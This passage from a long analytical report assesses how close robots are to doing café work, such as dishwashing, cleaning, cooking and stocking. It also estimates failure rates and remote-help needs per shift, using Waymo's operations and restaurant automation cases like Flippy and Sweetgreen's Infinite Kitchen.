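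On this evidence, cooking has probably moved up one level, to "significant limits in lab". The ingredient preparation that people did for Zippy is now possible for robots, and coaching is a first attempt at teaching them new dishes, but the new results don't include a complete pasta dish or salad. The rating may be too harsh for cafés. A café sells the same dozen items every day, so its owner could fine-tune a robot on those, and the robot wouldn't need to learn recipes from a few examples.

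### Dishes, surfaces and rubbish

Loading a dishwasher is hard for a robot. According to *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, by the humanoid robot company Figure, the robot has to separate dishes from a cluttered stack, turn them or pass them between hands, keep hold of slippery ones, and fit them into a rack with about a centimetre to spare. Rivière and Denain judged Figure's dishwasher demonstration the most complete. The robot loads and unloads dishes, adds detergent and starts the machine, about 40% slower than a person. It handles plates, bowls and glasses but not forks. A robot from another company, Sunday, has handled cutlery, but at a quarter of human speed or less.

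Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a four-minute run of 61 actions in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher. When its hands are full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. The run therefore doesn't show how often the robot would break china cups in a café.

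The evidence that robots can apply their skills in new places is better for wiping and tidying. By February, Physical Intelligence's robots had wiped counters, scrubbed a greasy pan and put things away in cupboards. The company said some of these demonstrations, though not the pan scrubbing, took place in homes that were not in the training data. In the April tests, Ai and colleagues tried π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, which included tidying things away and cleaning up spills. It followed a high share of the instructions and clearly beat two earlier models. The share of instructions followed can be much higher than the share of jobs finished. A hypothetical robot with a 90% chance of following each instruction would complete a sequence of five only 59% of the time.

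The researchers also tested whether the robot would follow instructions that contradicted its training data, in which clearing a table meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When they told the robot to do the reverse, earlier models did poorly and π0.7 did much better. A café robot would need to follow such instructions when, for example, a manager changes where paper cups go.

Wiping can therefore reasonably be rated "validated in lab". Cleaning a whole kitchen stays at "significant limits" because the new results don't combine dishes, storage and surfaces in one job. Rivière and Denain also note that developers had not tested how robots handle dried food rather than fresh, or a nearly full dishwasher. Task length is also a difficulty, since cleaning up at closing time takes far longer than four minutes. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that lets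 its models handle tasks of more than ten minutes.

Robots have improved most at taking out the rubbish. In February, no robot had lifted a full bag out of an indoor bin or tied one closed. Tesla's humanoid had picked up a bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, and a one-armed wheeled robot from Loki Robotics had carried a bag out of a building by elevator, about ten times slower than a person. A robot running π0.7 can open the cupboard under a sink, pull out the bin, remove the bag, fit a new one and put the bin back, about as well as a robot running a model fine-tuned for the task. Ai and colleagues scored these runs out of 12 points, so a robot could earn 10 and still leave the bin without a proper liner. They gave no points for tying the old bag or carrying it outside. Different robots have now done nearly every part of the job except tying the bag, but none has done all of it, so the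 rating probably stays at "significant limits in lab".

### Stocking shelves and moving about

Rivière and Denain rated only one handling task, picking things up and putting them down, as "production deployment". Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, moves goods as different as books and bags of Skittles between storage compartments at close to human speed. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. When Vulcan can't handle an item, it signals for a person to help, which is called an *intervention*.

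The rating doesn't apply to restocking a café, though the work is similar. Vulcan works in an area closed to people and can barely move from its spot. Another warehouse robot, Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. In a café, a robot would have to fetch the milk from a storeroom, open the fridge and find room behind yesterday's cartons.

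One test of π0.7 resembles restocking. The training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the reverse. When researchers told π0.7 to put the food back in the fridge, it succeeded only with the help of generated pictures of the next step. The test is small, but it suggests that a robot that can take food out of a fridge can't necessarily stock the fridge.

Moving around is the robots' most developed ability. By February, wheeled robots had been delivering meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, travelling at about 7 km/h. Robots like these occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. Other wheeled robots carry supplies between hospital floors. Doors and elevators still slow robots down, and Loki's robot took at least five times as long as a person to use an elevator.

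According to Rivière and Denain, handling objects is harder for robots than navigation for three reasons. Small position errors rarely matter when a robot crosses a room, but a gripper that is 10 cm off will miss a glass. The gripper also has to press hard enough to hold the glass without breaking it, while a moving robot mostly has to avoid contact. Finally, developers can be more confident that navigation skills trained in simulation will work in reality than they can be for handling skills.

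A café is harder for a robot to move around in than a hospital corridor, because the space behind the counter is narrow and customers leave bags on the floor. Wheels work better than legs on a flat floor. According to Scientific American, the roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot because it may fall. Few cafés have that much room between the counter and the nearest table.

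### One task for 24 hours

Most of these results come from short trials, but running a kitchen station takes hours of unbroken work. The best-known long run took place in spring 2025, when the Californian company Dyna Robotics set a pair of fixed arms to folding cloth napkins for 24 hours. The arms had to take a napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that they folded more than 850 without help, at 60% of human speed and with a success rate of 99.4%. Early reports, such as SiliconANGLE (2025), put the number at more than 700.

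That is about five failures a day, a low error rate that still adds up over many shifts and tasks. The speed is less impressive than it sounds because the person in the comparison would be slow. At 850 napkins a day, the robot took about 100 seconds for each, so the person would need a full minute to make four folds.

The main advance was reliability. Other models at the time often got stuck during long runs and levelled off at about 80% on complex tasks, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025), although that comparison seems to come from Dyna. Dyna's robots have since done paid work, folding more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% meeting the quality standard, according to Rivière and Denain. The German technology news site heise online reports that the robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries.

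Towels are all much alike, however, and they arrive at the same table every time. The napkin run is good evidence that a robot can keep doing one narrow task after training for it. A café could use such a robot at a sandwich counter if the ingredients always arrived in the same trays, but the run provides very little evidence of how well a robot would work if it also had to notice spills.

### Touch, hands and data

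Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous however much money investors spend on training them. Brooks taught robotics at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His main reason is touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025), and most robots have nothing comparable. Video does not provide the missing information, because a recording of a hand lifting a wet glass shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. In September 2025 Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

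Robots may be able to do more with cameras alone than roboticists expected. The Robot Olympics is a set of hard household challenges, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Its creator says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had thought both tasks would need force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. A camera can't measure pressure, but it can show that a key hasn't gone in or that a knife has left bread bare, and the robot can then try again. The results were still weak. Success across the company's Olympic tasks averaged about 52%, turning the key took five times as long as a person needs, and the robot had not been shown to open any other lock.

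Developers can also give robots a sense of touch. Figure's latest robot has a sensor in each fingertip that detects forces as small as three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, and a camera in each palm for when its hand blocks the view from its head. Figure shows the robot picking a single pill out of a box and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe, but doesn't give success rates. That is sensitive enough to handle a paper cup. Fingertip sensors still provide far less touch sensing than the receptors across a human hand, but café work may not require that much.

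Brooks's forecast is also limited to humanoids, but a café can use any machine that does the job. Dyna's towel-folding robots are arms fixed in place. The robots in the π0.7 tests all had simple two-fingered grippers, yet they made espresso and changed bin bags. The missing sense of touch probably matters most for slippery, fragile or hidden things, such as wet glasses and the underside of a blocked drain, and less for wiping a table.

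Researchers are split on whether more data will make up for robots' poor senses. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news service's summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics calls the idea fundamentally flawed, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that worked for language don't work for robots. According to the summary, current robots are also highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. That fits most systems, but it is too strong for π0.7, which scored 60 to 80% on new tasks.

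Several recent experiments support the case for gathering more data, particularly video of people at work, which is far cheaper to collect than teleoperated runs. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that such video could nearly double a robot's performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings, provided the model had first trained on varied enough robot data. *EgoScale* (2026), a project by Nvidia and two American universities, trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video and found steady gains each time the amount of video was multiplied. Variety also matters. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data than when they removed a random fifth. By that logic, recordings from a hundred different cafés would be more useful than the same number of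 hours from one.

The largest test so far is DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August after training it on more than a million hours of first-person video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter article, gives its scores on 14 tasks after some further training on robots. The overall score was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million, an average gain of 11 points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, the score would reach about 64% with the ten million hours Dyna hopes to collect, and reaching 90% would take more than two billion. Video alone therefore looks like a slow way to make robots reliable.

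Performance on a single task can improve much more abruptly than the average across tasks. Turning the key of a lockbox was one of the tasks that had seemed to need a sense of touch. The robot's success rate at it stayed at 0% with up to 100,000 hours of video and reached 90% with a million hours.

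## How often a robot needs human help over a shift

A robot that succeeds nine times in ten at turning a key is far too unreliable for a café, where a shift involves hundreds of actions that can each go wrong. The hypothetical café makes about 100 drinks in eight hours. If each drink takes five actions (grinding, brewing, steaming, pouring and setting down the cup), the drinks alone require 500 actions.

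Suppose each action succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all 500 succeed is

P(no failures) = p⁵⁰⁰

and the average number of failures is 500 × (1 − p).

| Success rate per action | Shifts without a failure | Average failures per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.99% | 95% | 0.05 |

At a 99% success rate, the robot would complete about one shift in 150 without a failure. At 99.99%, it would fail about once every 20 shifts.

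These results depend heavily on what counts as one action, so a success rate means little unless the company also explains how much work each attempt covers. Figure's humanoid performed 61 actions in its four-minute dishwasher run. At that pace, a robot would perform 7,320 actions in an eight-hour shift, and if it succeeded at 99.99% of them, it would have at least one failure in just over half its shifts.

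### Retries, bad days and costly mistakes

Many failures don't require a person, because a robot that misses a cup can reach for it again. If each attempt works 99% of the time and the robot gets two attempts at each action, both will fail only once in 10,000 actions. The share of shifts without a call for help then rises from 0.7% to 95%.

That is too optimistic, since a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose a fifth of failures have a cause that trying again can't fix, such as a lid that has stuck. The chance that an action ends in a call for help is then

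0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.002

which is about one call per shift, and only 35% of shifts pass without one. A third attempt would barely change this. The robot would need a different way of opening the lid.

A retry also requires the robot to notice the failure and the item to still be usable. A robot can pick up a dropped spoon, for example, but can't repair a burnt sandwich. Rivière and Denain consider cooking particularly hard partly because its timing makes errors impossible to undo.

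Failures also tend to cluster. Suppose a robot performs 500 actions per shift and succeeds at 99.99% of them on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth the supplier sends a different paper cup and the rate drops to 99%. The average is close to 99.9%, but 86% of shifts pass without a failure, compared with 61% if the robot succeeded at the average rate every day. The bad day averages five failures, and an owner who tried the robot for a week could easily miss it.

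A count of failures also leaves out what each one costs. In the invented café, suppose a spoiled latte wastes $1 of ingredients and a serious allergic reaction to the wrong milk costs the owner $200,000. Five spoiled lattes a shift would cost $5, while one such reaction every 10,000 shifts would cost an average of $20 a shift, apart from the harm to the customer. The robot probably wouldn't call for help when it poured the wrong milk, because it wouldn't have detected anything unusual. So a low number of interventions isn't enough to show that a robot is safe.

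### How many robots one person can help

The number of robots one remote helper can serve depends on how often each robot needs help and how long the help takes. If each robot needs λ interventions per eight-hour shift, each intervention takes *m* minutes, and the helper spends a share *u* of the shift on them, the number of robots is

N = 480u ÷ (λm)

The helper needs some idle time, because calls arrive at random and some robots would otherwise wait too long. With one helper, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as *m* × *u*/(1 − *u*), where *m* is the average length of a call and *u* is the share of time the helper is busy. If calls average three minutes, robots wait an average of four and a half minutes when the helper is busy 60% of the time, and 27 minutes when the helper is busy 90% of the time.

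| Interventions per robot per shift | Minutes per intervention | Robots per helper, 60% busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 19 | 4.5 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 0.5 | 3 | 192 | 4.5 minutes |
| 0.5 | 10 | 57 | 15 minutes |

Sharing calls among several helpers shortens the wait. If ten helpers serve 192 robots that each need five three-minute interventions, the helpers are still busy 60% of the time, but the average wait falls to about five seconds. Large operators therefore have an advantage over a café owner who hires one person to watch a few robots.

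Pooling works because the robots need help at unrelated times. If a chain sent the new paper cups to 100 cafés on the same day, its helpers would get about 500 calls instead of the usual five. At three minutes each, they would fill more than three shifts.

When several robots need help at once, someone has to choose which one to help. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (*Scaled Autonomy*, 2019) trained a program to make that choice by learning from a person's choices among a few robots. The program then chose for the person when there were too many robots for a person to watch. The researchers tested it with twelve people on a simulated navigation task.

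*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) has robots request help, and software assigns them to a much smaller group of remote supervisors. The researchers ran simulations with 100 robots and a physical test in which two people helped four robot arms over the internet. They judged each way of assigning helpers by its *return on human effort*, the fleet's average performance divided by the human effort it required. A café chain could use a similar measure, dividing drinks sold by paid minutes of human help.

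### Fixes that need hands

All of these ratios assume that a person can solve the problem remotely. *IIFL* (2023), a later study of robot fleets, distinguishes teleoperation from a "hard reset", in which someone physically rescues a robot that can't recover, such as a delivery robot lying on its side. The study's model treats both as actions a supervisor can take, but a hard reset in a café also requires someone to travel there.

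A remote helper can solve some physical problems by teleoperation, such as using the robot's arms to pick up a dropped cup, but can do little if an arm has jammed, the gripper has broken or the network is down. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots are the closest example to a café shift. According to Rivière and Denain, the company says the robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

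The invented café has about six exceptions a shift. Suppose a remote helper can settle four of them in three minutes each, and the other two need an on-call worker on site for 15 minutes, including the trip. If both workers are busy 60% of the time, the remote helper can serve 24 cafés anywhere in the world, while the on-call worker can serve only nine, all within about ten minutes' travel. If better robots eliminated 90% of the remote calls, the remote helper could serve 240 cafés, but the on-call worker could still serve only nine.

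If a robot needs an average of two on-site fixes a shift, occurring at random, 86% of shifts would need at least one visit. For a café to have a 95% chance of getting through a week of daily shifts without a visit, the rate would have to fall by more than 99%, to about one fix in every 136 shifts.

A café doesn't need to go a whole week without human help, though, if a contractor already comes each night to clean and restock. A second coffee machine would usually let a repair wait until that visit. If each machine has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down during a shift, and the breakdowns are unrelated, both will break down in only one shift in 100. But a spare machine won't help with a blocked drain that is flooding the floor.

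### Why rare situations are hard to learn

A situation that comes up once in 10,000 shifts would occur about once every 27 years in a café with one shift a day. No single café could collect enough examples to train a robot on it. Across a chain of 1,000 cafés, it would occur about every ten days, giving the chain 50 examples in less than a year and a half.

Because training fits a model to the average of its recordings, a situation that appears in one recording out of a million has almost no influence on the result. Human interventions help identify the recordings that matter, because a robot requests help in situations it can't handle and the helper's correction shows what to do. *Fleet-DAgger* describes a setting in which any robot can share these corrections with the rest of the fleet, so a correction in one café could prevent the same mistake in the others. This works best if the cafés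 use similar equipment.

A large fleet also lets an operator check whether a fix has worked. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 shifts, the operator needs about 30,000 shifts without one. At one shift a day, that would take 82 years with one café or a month with 1,000 cafés. If the developers change the software during that month, they can't be sure the earlier shifts still count.

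### Waymo's remote and local staff

Driverless taxis provide the longest record of a physical service that has to handle rare events in public. Waymo had 3,000 cars in February 2026, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is 43 cars per agent, but not all the cars are on the road at once. They drove more than four million miles a week, so if they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were moving at any moment, or 23 per agent.

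The same figures give an upper limit on the average remote help per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used an average of about 1.8 minutes of paid agent time, including time spent waiting for requests.

Waymo's remote agents advise its cars but don't drive them. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, described the system in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance. When a situation is ambiguous, the car's software sends a request to an available agent trained for that type of problem. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software then accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool. Agents take seconds to answer on average, and the car usually resolves the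 question before the answer arrives.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo says its cars need less help per mile than they used to, but it withheld the rate as a trade secret, so λ in the formula is unknown for the best-established service of this kind.

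Still, Waymo's ratio gives some idea of what a café robot would need. A helper who served 43 robots, spent three minutes on each call and was busy 60% of the time could handle about two calls from each robot per shift. A robot that performed 500 actions in a shift would stay within that limit if it completed about 99.5% of them without help, including those that took more than one try. If robots become that reliable, as Dyna's arms nearly did at the narrow task of folding napkins, remote help may be less of an obstacle than work on site.

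Remote help can also be wrong. According to the senator's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice.

Much of Waymo's remaining human work is local. According to McNamara's letter, local workers far outnumber the remote agents. They include mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, staff who get the cars ready for passengers, security guards and depot supervisors. When a car crashes or breaks down, a specialised remote team deals with the police and arranges towing, but a person with a truck still has to collect the car. A count of cars per remote agent leaves out all of these people.

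### Crashes and closed freeways

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common.

At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a car that drove 1,300 miles a week would have one about every 22 years. The whole fleet, at four million miles a week, would have two or three a week. Waymo can therefore learn from events that one driver might experience only once or twice in a lifetime.

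The comparison has some weaknesses. It comes from Waymo, which raised the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The figure also averages together a 96% reduction in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and a reduction of only 48% in front-to-rear crashes. However, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

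The human benchmarks exclude freeways, where Waymo had its most visible trouble in 2026. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, then paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software to handle construction and emergency closures better before the rides resumed in the summer.

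After the update, three Waymo cars still entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued its service on city streets. It said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

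Later that month, Waymo announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over traffic that people direct by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recalls covered 4,488 cars, the entire driverless fleet. In the second case, cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them.

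The three cars at Burlingame are an example of clustered failure. Unlike human drivers, cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, and a regulator or the company may then have to stop the whole fleet from doing that kind of driving. The low crash rate didn't prevent this. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, also cautions that Waymo's software keeps changing, so miles from earlier versions may not describe the current one. In a chain of cafés with identical robots, a software fault that left milk out of the fridge could likewise close every branch on the same day.

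### Where kitchens differ from roads

A driverless car that loses contact with its remote staff can usually pull over. Aurora's driverless trucks can also leave the freeway safely if nobody answers, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A café robot can stop safely while wiping a table, but not always while frying food, because the oil stays hot and the food keeps cooking. Its designers would have to provide a safe way to stop each kind of work. For example, a fryer could lift the basket and turn itself off.

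However, most kitchen mistakes are much less dangerous than a car crash. A café can use a robot that spills one coffee in a thousand, as long as it doesn't spill any on people. For most tasks, kitchen robots may therefore not need to be as safe as Waymo's cars, although they would for tasks involving hot oil, allergens or food temperatures.

Remote advice is also more useful to a car than to a kitchen robot. A car that can't choose a path around a parked truck needs only a suggested one, because it can already drive. A robot that can't free a stuck lid may have identified the problem correctly but lack the skill to fix it. A helper would then have to teleoperate the arm, which takes longer than giving advice and is more sensitive to delays in the connection. Signals between Waymo's cars and its remote agents take about 150 milliseconds one way for agents in the US and 250 for those in the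 Philippines. Such delays matter little for advice, but they could make it hard for a teleoperator to catch a sliding cup.

The biggest difference may be that cars can travel to the people who maintain them. A Waymo car that needs cleaning or charging can drive to a depot, where one crew looks after many cars, and only a stranded car needs someone to come out. A café stays in one place, so every dirty floor, empty milk fridge and broken grinder needs either a robot that can deal with it or a visit from a person.

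Training data is also harder to share between kitchens than between Waymo's cars. Waymo chooses and equips its own cars, and traffic signs are broadly similar across American cities. Two cafés may have different coffee machines, fridges and floor plans, so a correction from one may not help much in the other. Sharing would be easier within a chain that has standard kitchens.

There may also be less public evidence about kitchen robots than about driverless cars. American regulators require driverless-car operators to report every crash with an alleged injury, so outsiders can check Waymo's crash figures, but not how often its cars need help. An owner who wants to know how often a kitchen robot needs help would have to get the figures from the supplier, with remote and on-site interventions counted separately, or run the robot long enough to find out.

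## What happened when restaurants and shops installed machines

Most of the machines that restaurants have bought so far are much simpler than the robots that fold napkins or wipe counters. A touchscreen, a conveyor belt or a row of ingredient dispensers does one kind of work in one place. Restaurants have used these machines long enough to see how they affect the remaining work and the number of people on shift. Most of the figures come from companies that sell or use the machines, and those companies publish bowls made per hour far more often than hours of human work.

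### Ordering kiosks

A kiosk takes orders and payment, which account for 200 of the 960 worker-minutes in the invented café. In 1999 a trade publication wrote that McDonald's was developing an electronic ordering system that might replace some of its staff. Twenty-five years later, Meyersohn reported in *McDonald's touchscreen kiosks were feared as job killers. Instead, something surprising happened* that restaurants had mostly moved their cashiers to other tasks. Shake Shack's chief executive said kiosks had shifted employees to looking after the dining area, taking food to customers and working in the kitchen. Some McDonald's restaurants with kiosks that accept cash created a new job, "guest experience lead", for people who help customers use the kiosks.

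Kiosks also added work for the kitchen. Customers order more at a kiosk because it displays offers of fries or a milkshake to everyone, while a cashier with 40 people waiting may not suggest them. Over the same years, phone apps and delivery services gave restaurants more bags to pack and hand over. RJ Hottovy, an analyst at the data firm Placer.ai, told Meyersohn that these tasks often took up the labour that kiosks saved.

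The same thing could easily happen in the invented café. Suppose a kiosk takes over all 200 minutes of ordering, customers buy 10% more, and someone spends 30 minutes a shift helping people with the screen. The extra sales add 46 minutes to the 460 spent on drinks and food. The café then saves 124 minutes, or 13% of the shift, far too little for one person to do the work of two.

The extra sales are not certain either. Researchers at Temple University found that kiosk customers with a line behind them felt more stressed and bought less food. The bowling chain Bowlero put kiosks in its lanes, but they went unused because neither staff nor customers had learned to use them properly. Hottovy argues that if kiosks improved speed, accuracy and sales, chains would have installed many more of them.

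In 2024, fast-food and similar counter-service restaurants in the United States employed nearly 150,000 more people than before the pandemic, an increase of 3%, according to Meyersohn. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet your new robot fry cooks*, put the increase at about 79,000, or 2%, though the two counts may not cover the same restaurants. Kiosks clearly haven't eliminated most of the industry's jobs, but these totals can't show whether each restaurant needs fewer people than it would without kiosks, because they also rise when chains open new branches.

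### A McDonald's with no cashiers

In December 2022, news outlets reported that McDonald's had opened an automated restaurant near Fort Worth, Texas. People cooked the food and put it on a conveyor, according to Huff's *McDonald's Is Testing Robot Servers in Texas*. A McDonald's spokesperson stressed that no robots were serving it, although Global News' *Burgers, fries and robots* reported that robots were serving Big Macs there.

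The machines had taken over ordering and carrying food the last few metres to customers. Customers inside ordered at kiosks. Those who ordered ahead in the app had a separate drive-through lane, where a conveyor brought them their food (McGraw Hill, *McDonald's Tests Its First Automated Restaurant*, 2023). The app used the customer's location to tell the kitchen when to start cooking. The restaurant had no seats, so McDonald's had eliminated table cleaning without automating it.

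The restaurant had no cashiers and no dining room, but a McDonald's spokesperson told the Guardian that it had about as many staff as any other branch, all of them making and packing orders, according to Freethink's *McDonald's opens its first automated restaurant in Texas*. McDonald's had a motive for saying this, since critics were accusing it of replacing its workers. If the statement is right, the machines helped the same number of people serve customers faster, which McDonald's said was the purpose of the test.

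Earlier that year, McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, had told investors that automation would not solve the industry's staffing problems any time soon. The company had spent a lot of time and money looking into it. Deseret News quotes him as saying that restaurants don't necessarily have the floor space for the machines, which would also require large investments in utilities and ventilation.

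### Flippy at the fry station

Miso Robotics, a Californian company, has tried to fit a robot into existing kitchens. It unveiled its burger-flipping arm, Flippy, in 2017, and by 2019 a later version was frying chicken tenders and Tater Tots at baseball stadiums. The third generation fries and portions more than 40 menu items. Rogelberg reports that Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, says it works twice as fast as a person, and that the new version is supposed to reduce the staff's contact with the machinery by 90%.

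Even if those figures are right, Flippy takes over only the frying, and the cook still does the other tasks. People outside the restaurant do some of the new upkeep. Miso hired a service firm called Roboworx to install and maintain its machines, according to Business Wire (2025).

Sales have been slow. Miso reported 17 installed units around early 2024. In June 2025, it said in a Business Wire press release that Flippy was in 20 locations, including Jack in the Box and White Castle restaurants. It planned weekly installations until the end of September, which would have added about 15 units at one a week. But at the end of 2025 it had 14 units, at White Castle and a business called Insert Coin, and had ended partnerships with CaliBurger and Panera. White Castle has said it wants Flippy in a third of its 350 restaurants, or more than 100 machines.

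Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2026), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports revenue of $514,798 for 2025, a third more than in 2024 but only slightly more than in 2023. Flippy rents for about $5,000 a month, so that revenue would equal a year's rent on fewer than nine machines. The direct cost of what Miso sold was $1.4 million, nearly three times its revenue, and its net loss was $19.5 million.

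Hull told Rogelberg that the first two generations of any such product are experiments and that the third is the one that spreads. There is little sign of that spread yet, although the type of customer may be changing. *Automation moves into the kitchen at Zesty Eatz in Great Falls* (Shores, November 2026) reported that the owner of a Montana restaurant had invested in automated equipment, including a Flippy.

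Rogelberg also interviewed Ajay Agrawal, an economist of AI at the University of Toronto, who thinks this approach limits what a robot can achieve. Commercial kitchens are tight, and staff who have to walk around a large machine may lose the time it saves. Agrawal expects the winners to redesign the restaurant around what robots do well and give people the rest of the work.

### Sweetgreen's Infinite Kitchen

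The salad chain Sweetgreen did roughly what Agrawal recommends. In 2021 it bought the start-up Spyce for about $50 million. In May 2023 it opened a restaurant in Naperville, Illinois, with Spyce's machine, the Infinite Kitchen, behind the counter.

According to NBC New York, the machine's dispensers hold nearly all the ingredients, and a conveyor carries each bowl past them. The bowl gets its dressing first, then greens, grains and toppings, and it turns a little at each stop so the next ingredient lands in an empty spot. At the end, the machine mixes the salad.

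This design avoids most of the trouble that robot arms have with food. Someone loads the tomatoes into a dispenser beforehand, so the machine never has to find or grip one, and the bowl is always in a known position. Some ingredients still caused problems. Goat cheese clumped, cherry tomatoes squashed easily, and the dispensers had to portion airy arugula as consistently as sunflower seeds.

| Work at the Naperville restaurant | Who or what did it in 2023 |
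|---|---|
| Taking orders | Tablets and an app, with an employee to help |
| Preparing ingredients | Staff |
| Stocking and calibrating the dispensers | Staff |
| Filling and mixing bowls | Machine |
| Adding herbs, avocado and fish | Staff |
| Checking finished orders | Staff |
| Spotting empty or faulty dispensers | Screens, watched by staff |
| Cleaning the machine after closing | Staff |

Sweetgreen added a new position, a host who helped customers order, according to Nation's Restaurant News. If a dispenser stopped working, staff could move its ingredients to another one or add them by hand. The restaurant had no backup line where staff could quickly make bowls if the whole machine failed.

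Timothy Noonan, Sweetgreen's head of operations strategy, told CNBC that restaurants with the machine could run with roughly half the usual workers. A few weeks later, the company said it had hired one-third fewer people at Naperville than at a comparable new restaurant with similar sales, QSR Magazine reported. The second figure is probably the better guide because it describes actual hiring rather than what Sweetgreen thought possible.

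The difference between the two also fits the list of tasks. The investment bank T.D. Cowen estimated that half of Sweetgreen's staff prepared food and the other half assembled orders. In a restaurant with six people in each group, a machine that did all the assembly without help would cut the crew from 12 to six. A cut of one-third leaves eight, so two of the six assembly workers have in effect become the host and the person who finishes bowls and refills dispensers.

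Part of the saving came from not adding workers for the lunch rush. A traditional Sweetgreen brings in extra workers for five-hour shifts to cover a peak that lasts about 90 minutes. At Naperville, the machine handled the peak, so the same team could stay on all day. A machine can therefore save wages even if it is half-idle most of the afternoon, provided the extra workers were there only for the rush.

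The restaurant did well at first. In June 2023 its margin was 26%, compared with 20.4% for the chain that quarter, and new restaurants usually start well below 20%. This figure covers one month at one restaurant, which also had the attraction of being new. Sweetgreen leaves depreciation out of restaurant-level profit, so the margin doesn't account for the cost of buying the machine.

Faster preparation also made slow ordering more noticeable. In an ordinary Sweetgreen, customers decide while walking along the counter and looking at the ingredients. At Naperville they had to choose from a screen, and one reviewer complained of a line out of the door because people took several minutes to order. If each customer takes three minutes, the restaurant's five tablets can handle 100 orders an hour, while the machine can make several hundred bowls an hour. Orders placed by phone can use the remaining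 capacity, but walk-in customers may not notice the machine's speed.

### 500 bowls an hour

In November 2025 Sweetgreen agreed to sell Spyce for $186.4 million to Wonder, which cooks and delivers food for dozens of restaurant brands from shared kitchens. The most quoted comparison between the machine and a person comes from Wonder's chief executive, Marc Lore. *Marc Lore's robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he said he didn't know a person's exact output, then put it at "probably 30 an hour, maybe 45".

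Taken literally, the comparison makes one machine equal to 11 to 17 people. A comparison with a restaurant is more useful. In 2023 QSR Magazine reported the machine's output as 400 to 500 dishes an hour, 50% more than the two assembly lines of a typical Sweetgreen combined. Those two lines must therefore make around 300 dishes an hour in total, which would take at least seven people at Lore's rates. The machine replaces those people only when there are enough customers to keep them busy, and it doesn't replace the people who chop the vegetables.

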